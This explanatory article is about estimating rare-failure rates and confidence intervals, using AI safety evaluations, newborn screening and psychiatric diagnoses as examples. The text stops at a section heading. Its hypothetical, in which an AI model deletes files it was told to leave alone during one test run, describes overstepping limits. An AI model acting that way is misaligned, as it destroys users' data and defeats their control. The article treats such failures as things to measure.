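# How to report confidence when a rare failure turns up in a large series of assessments

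## What a few failures in thousands of assessments can show

Doctors, forensic examiners, auditors and testers of artificial intelligence (AI) all run long series of assessments in which failures are rare. One patient in a large trial may develop a liver injury, or an AI model may break a rule in one test out of many. Statisticians have had methods for interpreting such small counts since the 1920s and 1930s, and most need little more than school algebra. People still misinterpret the counts, often because they take the answer to one question as the answer to another.

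Suppose an evaluator runs an AI model through 10,000 test tasks and finds one in which the model appears to have deleted files it was told to leave alone. The evaluator needs to know whether the model did delete the files or the grading software misread a harmless transcript. If the deletion happened, the evaluator also needs to know how often the model does this, and whether that rate holds for ordinary users, whose requests may look nothing like the test tasks. Carefully rereading the transcript may settle whether the deletion happened, but it provides almost no information about the rate. Even a perfect estimate of the rate on the test tasks would describe only those tasks.

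### Is the finding real?

The base rate is how common the failure is in the runs assessed, before anyone sees a test result. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the assessment catches, and the false positive rate is the share of clean runs that it wrongly flags. An evaluator looking at a flag wants something else, the probability that the flagged run is a true failure, which statisticians call the positive predictive value. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, connects the four:

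positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

Suppose 100,000 runs contain 10 real failures, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. A monitor with 90% sensitivity catches 9 of them. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it also flags about 100 of the 99,990 clean runs. Only 9 of the about 109 flags are real failures, a positive predictive value of about 8%. On a model that fails once in every 100 runs, the same monitor would flag 900 real failures and 99 clean runs in 100,000 runs, a positive predictive value of 90%.

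In the statistical appendix to its 2016 report on forensic science, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) gives the rule in a handier form. The Bayes factor is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, here 900. The odds against a failure are the prior probability of no failure divided by the prior probability of a failure, here 9,999. The positive predictive value is the Bayes factor divided by the sum of the two numbers, 900 ÷ 10,899, which is again 8%. A flag for a rare failure is credible only when false flags are even rarer than the failure. PCAST also warns against a common defence of weak tests, that the test succeeds only occasionally but succeeded this time, because false hits will match or outnumber true ones if true ones are rare enough.

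A single flag is weak evidence of a real failure. If the grading software wrongly flags 1 clean run in 10,000, a model that never fails will still get one flag on average over 10,000 runs, and at least one about 63% of the time. But the evaluator can check a flag with little effort by reading the transcript, looking for the missing files and repeating the run. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper about tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour, points out that a single reproduced failure settles whether the model is capable of the behaviour at all, which no clean record can do.

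### How common is it?

The arithmetic is simplest when there are no failures. If a model fails with probability p on each run, it passes one run with probability 1 − p, and all of n independent runs with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls as p rises, so setting it to 0.05 gives the highest p at which a run of n passes would still have a one-in-twenty chance.

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If the evaluator had seen no failures in 10,000 runs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 3 in 10,000, or 1 in 3,300. The approximation is good even for short series. At n = 20 it gives 15%, while the exact bound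 is 14%.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells one of their examples, about a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before imaging. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has been given to 167 patients without causing any. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's known risk. But a new agent as dangerous as the old one would have a 78% chance of causing no serious reactions in 167 patients, so the record barely distinguishes the two.

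A decade later, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons the same reminder in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They took published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, none of which had reported a major blood-vessel injury leading to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limit on the risk of such an injury still ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series. They called it "premature or even irresponsible" to recommend such an operation as the method of choice based on one series.

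The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) report in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that people have also used it to bound the number of failures in the next series, which it does not do. If the true rate equaled the bound, repeating the whole series would produce three failures on average, and four or more about 35% of the time.

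Once a failure has turned up, the evaluator needs a lower limit as well. The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, applies the same reasoning at both ends. It is easiest to state for the expected count, the average number of failures over many repeats of the whole series. McGill University's *Confidence limits for the expectation*, a teaching sheet, works through a count of six. The lower limit, 2.20, is the expected count at which six or more failures would turn up only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit, 13.06, is the expected count at which six or fewer would turn up that rarely. When runs are many and failures few, these limits no longer depend on the number of runs (the binomial distribution becomes a Poisson distribution), so one short table serves any long series.

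| Failures seen | 95% limits on the expected count | The same limits as a rate, for 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 1 in 2,700 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 1 in 395,000 to 1 in 1,800 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 1 in 41,000 to 1 in 1,400 |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.8 | 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 1,100 |
| 6 | 2.2 to 13.1 | 1 in 4,500 to 1 in 770 |

The rates come from the unrounded limits. The top row shows 3.7 rather than the rule of three's 3 because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% error at each end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the top. This is why teaching notes at the University of York give 3.6% as the limit for 0 in 100, while other sources give 3%. PCAST prefers the one-sided limit for error rates because it considers understating them the main danger. Either limit is acceptable if the evaluator says which one it is.

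For the evaluator with one failure in 10,000 runs, the rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 395,000 to 1 in 1,800. The upper limit is 220 times the lower, which makes this a poor estimate. Another 10,000 clean runs would lower both limits but leave that ratio unchanged. The ratio shrinks only with more failures, to 30 with two and about 6 with six. McGrath and Burke (2023), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, recommend judging precision relative to the rate itself. According to their tables, estimating a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 50% of its value takes about 150,000 runs.

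One failure in 10,000 runs is useful mainly for the upper limit it puts on the failure rate. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would be expected to fail about ten times in 10,000 runs, and only about one such series in 2,000 would have one failure or none. So the single failure, though it looks alarming, is good evidence that the rate on these tasks is below 1 in 1,000. Kaur shows more generally that when the suspected rate is high enough, observing one failure favours the safer hypothesis, because more failures would be expected under the worse one. In shorter series, neither one failure nor none changes the odds much. With 520 prompts, and a choice between harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, one failure multiplies the odds on the higher rate by 1.54, and no failures multiplies them by 0.77.

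All of this assumes that the numerator and denominator count the same thing. Kaur takes an example from the model card, or published safety summary, for Claude 2, a language model from Anthropic. The model gave a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The exact interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers had drawn five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Nobody outside the company can therefore work out the rate per response, even though responses are what users receive.

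### Why the usual formula fails

Most textbooks teach a simpler interval, called the Wald interval, which is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on a normal approximation, in which the observed rate varies around the true one in a bell curve when there is enough data. With one failure in 10,000 runs, the standard error is almost exactly 1 in 10,000, so the interval runs from minus 0.96 to 2.96 failures per 10,000 runs. The negative lower limit is impossible, but the upper limit is worse because it looks plausible even though it is below the exact two-sided limit for a series with no failures. With no failures, the standard error is zero, so the formula gives an interval from 0 to 0.

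McGrath and Burke calculated how often the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate. With about 600 trials, it does so 45% of the time when the true rate is 1 in 1,000, and 6% of the time when it is 1 in 10,000. At the lower rate, about 94% of such series contain no failure, and each of those yields the empty interval. Bootstrapping, which resamples the observed data many times to see how the result varies, has the same problem because resampling only zeros produces more zeros. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes this collapse for both the bootstrap and the Student interval, another standard formula.

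Better methods exist, but they give somewhat different bounds. PCAST lists the one-sided 95% upper bounds from four of them for zero false positives in 100 tries. The right-hand column below substitutes each bound for p in (1 − p)^100, which gives the probability of seeing no false positives in 100 tries if the true rate equaled the bound.

| Method | Upper bound for 0 in 100 | Chance of a clean 100 at that rate |
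|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson (exact) | 0.030 | 5% |
| Wilson | 0.026 | 7% |
| Agresti-Coull | 0.032 | 4% |
| Jeffreys | 0.019 | 15% |

The Wilson method keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one, so the interval never has zero width. Agresti-Coull adds a few imaginary failures and successes to the data and then uses the textbook formula. Jeffreys is a Bayesian interval that starts from the equivalent of half a failure and half a success. PCAST, which wanted courts to hear an upper bound along with any error rate, regards the four results as very similar and accepts them all. The differences matter more for a safety claim. When 100 assessments produce no failures, the Jeffreys upper bound is more than a third below the exact one, and a true failure rate equal to the Jeffreys bound would produce that result about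 one time in seven.

The exact method errs in the other direction, giving intervals that are wider than necessary. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* shows that its real coverage always exceeds the stated 95%. McGrath and Burke estimate that it needs roughly 40% more data for the same relative precision. That seems acceptable where understating the upper bound is the more serious mistake.

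### Intervals for language models

Evaluators of AI models have been slow to adopt these methods. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo (2026) cites a finding that only 16% of 445 papers on AI benchmarks ran any statistical test. Arawjo also observes that when the leading companies draw error bars, they mostly draw one standard error either side. At best, such a bar has about a 68% chance of covering the true value. For one failure in 10,000, it would stretch from zero to 1 in 5,000, well below the exact upper limit of 1 in 1,800.

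*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) makes the fullest case in this field against the normal approximation, which rests on the central limit theorem (CLT). The researchers simulated 80,000 sets of test results with known true accuracies, at sizes from 3 to 100 questions, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the normal approximation's nominal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones stayed close to 95% at every size. Bowyer and colleagues recommend those two and consider the exact interval too wide.

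The 92.5% may mislead someone looking for rare failures, because the simulated accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and very few corresponded to a failure rate near 1 in 1,000. McGrath and Burke's 45% is a better guide at such rates. The same problem appears in real data from tests of AI agents that operate a computer. Agents tend to pass a given task every time or never, and testers usually allow three attempts. Under those conditions, according to *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), the textbook interval contains the true success rate 25% of the time, and the Wilson interval about 95%.

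*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, reports Wilson intervals on the grounds that they are tighter than exact intervals and stay stable near 0 and 1. These properties suit comparisons between models. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a weakness of exact intervals. When harmful outputs are rare, a sample of practical size often contains none, so the lower limit is zero. The interval still puts an upper limit on the rate, but it cannot show that the rate is above zero.

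### The case against cautious bounds

Winkler and colleagues object to the habit of quoting a deliberately high bound, because people eventually use it in other calculations, where it may err in the unsafe direction. Their case was a screening test for newborns that had given about 13,000 correct negatives before its first positive. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false positive rate, they calculated a probability of 0.018 that the child had the disorder. Using their own best estimate of that rate, 1 in 14,000, they got 0.053, almost three times as high, so the high bound had understated the child's risk.

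They instead recommend an informative prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate that the analyst writes down beforehand, based on other available knowledge, and then updates with the data. They argue that supposedly neutral priors are unsuitable because they give different results when there are zero events. In the contrast-agent example, the 95% upper limit ranges from almost nothing to 1.8%, depending on which neutral prior the analyst picks. Each of these priors also puts half its weight on a reaction rate above 50%, which nobody would believe of such a drug.

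The proposal's prior for the new agent had an average equal to the old agent's risk, 0.15%, and allowed a 5% chance that the new agent was more than five times as risky. After 167 patients without an event, the estimate fell to 0.022%, with an upper limit of 0.11%. The proposal looks weakest in its dependence on this prior. An agent as risky as the old one would have a 78% chance of producing the same record, yet that record cut the estimated risk by a factor of seven. The drop was this large partly because the prior already had most of its weight close to zero. Another analyst could have chosen a prior with the same average and a quite different shape.

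Defenders of plain reporting make roughly that reply. PCAST notes that some commentators would have expert witnesses report the measured rates and leave the weighing to the jury, because people hold very different prior beliefs and many jurors may not understand how those beliefs alter the result. Bowyer and colleagues favour Bayesian intervals but keep to flat priors, because the knowledge needed to justify a more informative prior is usually missing or unreliable. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) adds that priors have practical drawbacks, including that users find them hard to construct.

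The objection about later calculations still stands, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes a related one, that pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several bounds. If each of twenty categories of harm has 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound for each category is 0.3%, and so is the average of the twenty bounds. But the 20,000 clean runs together limit the average rate to 0.015%. An upper bound is a sound way to describe how bad the rate could be, but it is a poor input to a formula that calls for an estimate. If the evaluator publishes the number of failures and the number of runs beside the bound, readers making decisions can start from the data.

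### Clustering and selection

Every interval so far treats the runs as independent, and they seldom are. Test writers produce prompts from a limited stock of templates, and a model that fails on one prompt tends to fail on others from the same template, so failures cluster. The standard correction divides the number of runs by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of runs per family of related prompts and ρ is the correlation within a family. With 25 runs per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 10,000 runs carry about as much information as 2,900 independent ones. In the extreme case, where 10,000 runs repeat 100 scenarios and the scenario alone decides the outcome, one failing scenario counts as 1 failure in 100, with an exact upper limit above 5%. Human examiners' errors cluster too. In an Ames Laboratory study of firearms examiners,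 which PCAST reviewed, 218 examiners made 22 false identifications, and 5 of them made 20 of the 22, so the overall error rate of 1.5% of conclusive comparisons was not typical of individual examiners. Analysts can allow for clustering by resampling whole families instead of single runs, but *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that bootstrapped intervals become erratic when samples are small and rates extreme, and proposes adding an artificial extra individual to steady them.

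A selection effect arises when someone examines a case because it already looked unusual among many. PCAST illustrates this with a forensic match. If an examiner compares a crime-scene sample with one suspect's, some Bayesian statisticians would start from even odds. If the match came from a search through 100,000 stored samples, they would start from odds of 100,000 to 1 against. With the Bayes factor of 900 used earlier, the match is 99.9% likely to be right when there was one suspect and 0.9% likely when there was a search, even though the two samples resemble each other just as closely. An evaluator who searches 10,000 transcripts for anything odd is doing the same kind of search. The finding is much stronger if the evaluator named file deletion as the target in advance, even if the transcript is identical.

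### Does the rate carry over?

An interval accounts only for chance variation within the test. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from its accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. NIST, the US standards agency that published the work, explains in its announcement that intervals for the wider universe are larger because they also allow for the choice of questions. Two models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not in the wider universe.

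Even the wider universe consists of questions like those in the test. This matters, Kaur argues, because a model could fail only on one kind of request, which makes up a tiny share of the test and most of what users send. The test could then find no failures while the model fails its users most of the time. Without some assumption linking the two settings, a test with no failures therefore places no upper limit on the failure rate in use. To measure how far apart the settings are, Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale of textual similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 with one another and 0.06 with the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, however. Test prompts written to imitate attackers might resemble real attacks quite well, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used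 to check.

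## The first positive result in a newborn screening programme

Winkler and colleagues used a newborn-screening example to argue against cautious bounds, and the child in it was Casey Smith, the daughter of one of them. In January 1995 hospital staff in North Carolina took a few drops of blood from her heel, as they do with most babies, and some of it went to an experimental test at Duke University Medical Center. The test uses a mass spectrometer, which sorts molecules by mass, to look for fats that the body has failed to break down. About 13,000 newborns had been tested over three years before Casey had the first positive result for any of the disorders it covers. Her blood contained too much of a molecule called C14:1, a sign that she might lack an enzyme needed to digest certain long-chain fats.

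Without treatment, the deficiency often causes sudden death or severe illness after a few months of life. Casey seemed healthy, but a six-week-old baby would not necessarily show symptoms. The doctor thought a special diet and other precautions could save her life. When her parents pressed him for the probability that she had the deficiency, he put it at 80 to 90%.

Her father, James Smith, worked at Duke's business school, as did Robert Winkler, an expert in Bayesian statistics. They calculated their own figure while the family waited for follow-up tests. *Casey's Problem* (Smith and Winkler, 1999) tells the family's story, and *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) explains the method to doctors.

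### From 100% to 1.7%

Smith and Winkler settled on a base rate of 1 in 250,000, which was partly a guess. The doctor estimated that long-chain deficiencies of all kinds occur in about 1 in 40,000 newborns, and that Casey's was among the rarer of the eight known kinds. North Carolina had autopsied every sudden infant death of the previous five years and traced none to Casey's kind.

If the test catches every true case, it flags one sick baby in 250,000 newborns, plus 250,000 × f healthy ones, where f is the false positive rate. The positive predictive value is therefore very nearly

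1 ÷ (1 + 250,000 × f)

The observed false positive rate was 0 in 13,000. With f = 0 the formula gives 100%, so Casey certainly has the deficiency. With the rule-of-three bound, f = 3/13,000, the test flags about 58 healthy babies for every sick one, and the probability is 1.7%. (Winkler and colleagues later printed it as 0.018.)

Both answers fit the data because the disease is much rarer than any rate 13,000 tests can measure. The middle column below gives the chance that 13,000 healthy newborns would all test negative at each false positive rate.

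| False positive rate | Chance of 13,000 negatives | Probability that Casey has the deficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 80% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 88% | 29% |
| 1 in 14,000 | 40% | 5.3% |
| 3 in 13,000 | 5% | 1.7% |

Nobody could tell from a single run whether its chance was 88% or 99%, but Casey's probability is 29% in the first case and 80% in the second.

### The Bayesian answer

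Smith and colleagues narrowed the range by using what they knew about other tests. Screening tests for HIV or drugs wrongly flag between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 people. The Duke test looked capable of doing better, but nobody had tried it on a large population. They chose a beta distribution as the prior, equivalent to having seen one false positive in 1,000 tests. Updating this type of prior only takes addition, so one false positive in 1,000 tests plus none in 13,000 makes one in 14,000. The updated distribution is still wide, with 90% of its weight between about 1 in 270,000 and 1 in 4,700. But the chance that the next healthy baby tests positive is the average over all the possible rates, which is 1 in 14,000, and that gives Casey a 5.3% probability of having the deficiency.

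The answer depends on the prior. Smith and colleagues also tried a tighter prior with the same average, which gave a false positive rate of 1 in 2,300 and put Casey's probability at 0.9%. A looser, more optimistic prior gave a rate of 1 in 30,000 and a probability of 11%. Neither probability is close to the doctor's figure. For a probability of 80%, the expected false positive rate would have to be one in a million, which under the original prior would take 999,000 tests without a false positive.

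The doctor later explained that he had considered the false positive rate "essentially zero". As Smith and Winkler point out, the base rate was essentially zero too, and the chance that a positive is real depends on how the two compare. He also argued that Casey's sample looked like those of known patients, who had all stood out clearly. Smith and Winkler treat this as a well-known bias, judging by resemblance and forgetting how rare the category is. That seems a little unfair to him, because the size of a reading contains information that is lost when it is recorded only as "positive". *Infants suspected to have very-long chain acyl-CoA dehydrogenase deficiency from newborn screening*, a later study of flagged babies, reports a positive predictive value of 23% for C14:1 readings of at least 0.7 micromoles per litre, 54% for at least 1.0 and 94% for at least 2.0. But those figures are based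 on many positives with known outcomes, and the Duke programme had none in 1995.

### Why more negatives would not have settled it

The problem is more general than Casey's case. Let t be the share of all newborns who get a true positive and f the share who get a false one. The chance of n negatives followed by one positive is

(1 − t − f)^n × (t + f)

The positive predictive value is t ÷ (t + f), where t and f are the rates of true and false positives among all newborns screened. The chance of a long run of negatives depends only on t + f, so such a run can show that positives are rare but not what share of them are true. For example, suppose two tests each flag 1 newborn in 50,000, and 90% of the flags are correct on one test but only 10% on the other. Both tests have the same 77% chance of producing 13,000 negatives in a row.

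This limits a proposal that Wesley Eddings of Johns Hopkins University made in a letter about Winkler and colleagues' paper. Eddings suggested avoiding doubtful priors by reporting the likelihood function, which shows how probable the data are at each possible rate. Winkler and colleagues agreed that this was useful, but replied that people usually have to make decisions, which requires a posterior probability. The case against relying on likelihood alone is even stronger for the positive predictive value, because at any given total rate of positives, every value from 0 to 100% makes the data equally probable.

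Smith and colleagues got their lower limit of 1.7% by taking the base rate from an outside source. With t fixed at 1 in 250,000, an upper bound on false positives gives a lower bound on the predictive value. The limit is only as accurate as that base rate, which may have been quite wrong. Laboratories now use C14:1 to screen for very-long-chain acyl-CoA dehydrogenase (VLCAD) deficiency, probably the disorder that the doctor suspected. Mitchell, Scott-Schwoerer and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Newborn Screening for VLCADD*, report that its recorded incidence in the Netherlands was 1 in 350,000 before screening began in 2007 and 1 in 55,000 afterwards. They suspect that screening finds many mild cases that would otherwise have gone undiagnosed. With a false positive rate of 1 in 14,000, the older figure would give Casey a probability of 4% and the newer one 20%, and part of that difference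 comes from what counts as having the disease.

Only positives that have been followed up give direct evidence about the predictive value. Flater (2019), in *Unreliable evidence in binary classification problems*, calculates that if a test has produced one positive and it proved true, the exact 95% interval for the predictive value runs from about 3% to 100%, whether the sample had a hundred people or a million. The doctor's mistake can also occur in software. Flater found that if a word has appeared only once, in a spam message, the email filter Bogofilter scores it 99% as a sign of spam, however many messages the filter has processed.

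By 1999 the North Carolina programme had tested 93,000 newborns. It had recorded ten true positives and one false positive for medium-chain deficiencies, which are more common, and only Casey's positive for long-chain deficiencies. The doctor's figure of 80 to 90% would have been a fair description of the programme as a whole, in which ten of twelve positives were true, but it was a poor guide to the rare disorder he was asked about. In Wisconsin, Mitchell and colleagues count 105 resolved positives for VLCAD deficiency among about 1.47 million newborns. Of these positives, 34 (32%) were true. *A Novel Tandem Mass Spectrometry Method for Rapid Confirmation* (ter Veld, Mueller and colleagues, 2009) reports that 3.1% of positives for the same disorder were true in an early German programme.

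Casey's result still warranted follow-up tests. Her probability of having the deficiency was 5.3%, about 13,000 times the base rate, and the tests needed only blood and urine and cost about $200. Any probability between 1.7% and 100% would have justified ordering them. The exact figure would have mattered much more if the next step had been surgery.

### What a second test adds

Suppose the doctor orders a second test that catches 99% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy babies. It would be a poor screening test, because it would flag 2,500 healthy newborns for every sick one. But babies who have already tested positive include only about 18 healthy ones for each sick one. If the two tests make their errors for unrelated reasons, a second positive multiplies the odds that Casey is sick by 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99. The odds go from 1 to 18 against to 5.5 to 1 in favour, a probability of 85%.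 A negative result would instead divide the 1 to 18 odds by 99, leaving about 1 chance in 1,800 that Casey is sick.

Such a test also resolves much of the disagreement about the starting figure. Someone who had believed the doctor's 90% would lower their estimate to 8% after one negative result. If a third test, equally accurate and with independent errors, were also negative, their estimate would fall below 0.1%.

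All of this depends on the errors being unrelated. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, give the chance that two tests both flag a healthy person as

f₁ × f₂ + covariance

Here f₁ and f₂ are the two false positive rates, and the covariance measures how much more often the errors coincide than they would if they were independent. With rates of 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 100, independent errors would coincide in 1 healthy baby in 1.4 million. Suppose instead that 90% of the first test's false positives come from something in the blood that also produces a positive on the second. The covariance is then about 1 in 16,000, which is 89 times the product of the two rates. Among healthy babies who reach the second test, 90.1% test positive again instead of 1%. A second positive therefore multiplies the odds by 0.99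 ÷ 0.901, or 1.1, and Casey's probability rises from 5.3% to 5.8%.

If only a tenth of the first test's false positives recur on the second, the chance of disease after two positives is 34% instead of 85%. If a share s of them recur, a second positive cannot multiply the odds of disease by more than 1/s, however accurate the second test is in other respects. Doctors often do not know s, because researchers have studied each test separately. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) calls independence a "strong assumption" in that situation.

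The laboratory first repeated Casey's test on another spot of blood from the same card and got an identical result. That made a mistake in handling the first spot less likely, but anything unusual in her blood on the day of sampling would have affected both spots. The same test on a new sample was normal, as were some other tests. She did not have the deficiency. The doctor suspected that her enzymes had been slow to mature after birth. In 1999 her father described her as a thriving four-year-old.

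Morishima, Shimada and colleagues have since found a common cause of such results, reported in *Characteristic Findings of Infants with Transient Elevation of Acylcarnitines in Neonatal Screening* (2025). They compared 19 false positives for VLCAD deficiency in one Japanese prefecture with 3 true positives and 30 babies who had tested negative. The babies with false positives had lost 9.2% of their birth weight by the time of sampling, compared with less than 4% in the other groups. An underfed newborn burns its own fat, which temporarily raises C14:1. Taking a new sample after the baby has fed well avoids this error, which retesting the same card would repeat.

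Checking a positive result does not always require a new sample. In Hamburg, 100 of 156,772 newborns screened between 2019 and 2021 had a high reading for isovaleric acidaemia, another inherited disorder. Murko, Dadkhah Aseman and colleagues (2022) found in *Neonatal screening for isovaleric aciduria* that one baby had the disease. The other 99 readings came from a by-product of antibiotics that the mothers had taken late in pregnancy. The by-product has the same molecular mass as the disease marker, so the standard method cannot separate the two, even when repeated. Twelve of the 99 readings were as high as those in classic cases, so even a close resemblance to known patients can mislead. The laboratory distinguished the two substances in the same blood samples by adding a step that separates molecules of equal mass.

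The Hamburg false positives also rose from 20 in 2019 to 53 in 2021, after an antibiotic of this kind came onto the German market in late 2016. A false positive rate measured before the antibiotic was introduced would not have predicted the later rate.

Babies with VLCAD deficiency may also have normal readings in a fresh sample once they are feeding well, as ter Veld and colleagues warn, so a normal repeat is weaker evidence of health than it looks. A Slovenian study, *Very Long-Chain Acyl-CoA Dehydrogenase Deficiency*, is more reassuring because all five confirmed patients had abnormal readings on a second card, and all 13 babies in whom doctors did not confirm the disease had normal ones. But with only five cases, the exact 95% interval for the share of patients whom a second card would catch goes down to 48%. In Kuwait, doctors dismissed 135 positives after normal repeat readings, but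 according to *Insights from the Newborn Screening Program for Very Long-Chain Acyl-CoA Dehydrogenase*, such readings do not exclude the disease.

Measuring the enzyme avoids the problem, because its activity does not depend on what the baby has eaten. In ter Veld and colleagues' study, the four confirmed patients averaged about 2% of normal activity, and every healthy person and every carrier of a single faulty gene copy had much higher activity than any of them. Wisconsin's clinics gave each flagged baby a gene test, an enzyme function test, or often both. Even so, they later reclassified two of their first 21 confirmed cases as carriers.

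## A rare psychiatric diagnosis among murder defendants

Casey Smith's doctors could check her result with a new blood sample, and laboratories could later measure the enzyme itself. Psychiatrists have no laboratory test for dissociative identity disorder, once called multiple personality disorder. They diagnose it when a person shows two or more distinct personality states and has memory gaps too large to be ordinary forgetting. A murder defendant may also have a strong motive for malingering, which means faking or exaggerating symptoms for gain.

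Dorothy Otnow Lewis, a psychiatrist at New York University, examined about 150 murderers over 13 years in the 1980s and 1990s and concluded that 14 of them had dissociative identity disorder. Lewis, Yeager and colleagues (1997) described 12 of the 14 in *Objective Documentation of Child Abuse and Dissociation in 12 Murderers With Dissociative Identity Disorder*. They wrote that the study established "once and for all" a link between severe early abuse and the disorder, and that psychiatrists can tell the disorder from malingering.

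### Where the cases came from

The paper gives the number of murderers Lewis examined, so a reader can calculate a rate. Fourteen of about 150 is 9%, with an exact 95% interval from about 5% to 15%. But the interval would apply to murderers in general only if the 150 were a random sample. Twenty-nine came from a study of death row inmates. Defence lawyers requested most of the other examinations, and courts, prosecutors and relatives requested several. A lawyer is more likely to call in a psychiatrist when the client has blackouts or hears voices, so 9% is probably higher than the rate among all murderers.

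The 14 diagnoses are also not independent, since Lewis examined all the subjects herself. Her training had led her to believe the disorder did not exist. According to Psychiatric News' *Proving Dissociative Identity Disorder Requires Extensive Documentation* (1998), she changed her mind in 1984, when a woman accused of murder switched to a male personality called Billy during an interview. Two years later she examined Johnny Frank Garrett, who had killed a nun in Texas, and diagnosed schizophrenia. Colleagues then saw Garrett change personality in a television interview and told her she had been wrong. She interviewed him again in 1991, met a personality who gave his name as Aaron Shockman, and revised the diagnosis. She may have learned to recognise a condition she used to miss, or begun to see it where it was absent. Either way, her sensitivity and false positive rate probably changed during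 the series, and any mistake in her method could have affected many of the 14 cases.

Nobody knows how common the disorder is among murderers. *Mental illness and violent behavior*, a 2017 review, found that almost all studies of mental illness and violent crime leave out dissociative disorders. *Chronic complex dissociative disorders and borderline personality disorder* puts the rate at about 1% in the general population and between 0.4% and 14% among psychiatric patients, depending on the sample. If 1% of the 150 had the disorder, Lewis would have seen one or two true cases, and a false positive rate of only about 8% would explain the other 12 or 13 diagnoses. If 9% had it, she could have been right every time. The count of 14 fits both possibilities, just as Casey's 13,000 negatives fitted very different tests, so support for the diagnoses must come from other evidence about the people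 who received them.

### Records made before the crimes

Lewis and her colleagues looked for that evidence in medical, psychiatric, school, social service, police, military and prison records. In eight cases they also had records about the parents. They read statements from relatives, childhood friends, teachers, probation officers and clergy, and they compared the handwriting in old letters and journals.

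The team found evidence of childhood trances and memory gaps in 8 of the 12 subjects, of hallucinated voices in 9, and of vivid, long-lasting imaginary companions in 10. In every case, at least three outside sources described marked changes in the subject's voice, manner and behaviour. For 10 subjects, samples from before their crimes showed strikingly different handwriting styles or signatures. The team also found objective evidence that 11 of the 12 had been severely abused. One subject's parents had deliberately set him on fire, and another had deep scars because someone had made him sit on a stove burner.

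Four of the subjects denied any abuse, although the team found documents recording it, and seven remembered only fragments. None had known of the disorder before the examination. When one man heard his diagnosis in court, he rejected it with an obscenity, though fellow prisoners had decided years earlier that he had multiple personalities.

A psychiatrist's questions cannot have influenced a record made twenty years earlier, when the defendant was nine. This makes the evidence much better than an interview alone, and close to the independent confirmation that a second test gave in Casey's case. It is hard to judge how much better, for two reasons.

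Lewis and colleagues chose the 12 subjects because documentation existed, so the abstract's statement that they corroborated symptoms "in all 12 cases" had to be true. A reader needs the figure for everyone who received the diagnosis, which is 12 of 14 for dissociative symptoms and 11 of 14 for abuse together with symptoms. A year later, Psychiatric News reported that 12 of the 150 had met the criteria for the disorder, omitting the two undocumented cases.

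The other reason is the lack of a comparison group. Lewis had examined about 136 murderers whom she did not diagnose with the disorder, and the paper does not report what a similar search of their records would have found. If such a search finds severe childhood abuse in 79% of murderers with the disorder (11 of 14) and 50% of those without it, a record of abuse multiplies the odds of the disorder by only 1.6. If the second figure is 5%, the record multiplies the odds by 16. Without knowing the second figure, we can use the records to confirm that a man was severely abused as a child, but we can't tell how strongly they support this diagnosis.

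The paper also reports that none of the 12 produced false memories or lied when asked about maltreatment. With no failures in 12, the rate among similar defendants could still be as high as 22% (the one-sided 95% upper bound).

### The dispute over malingering

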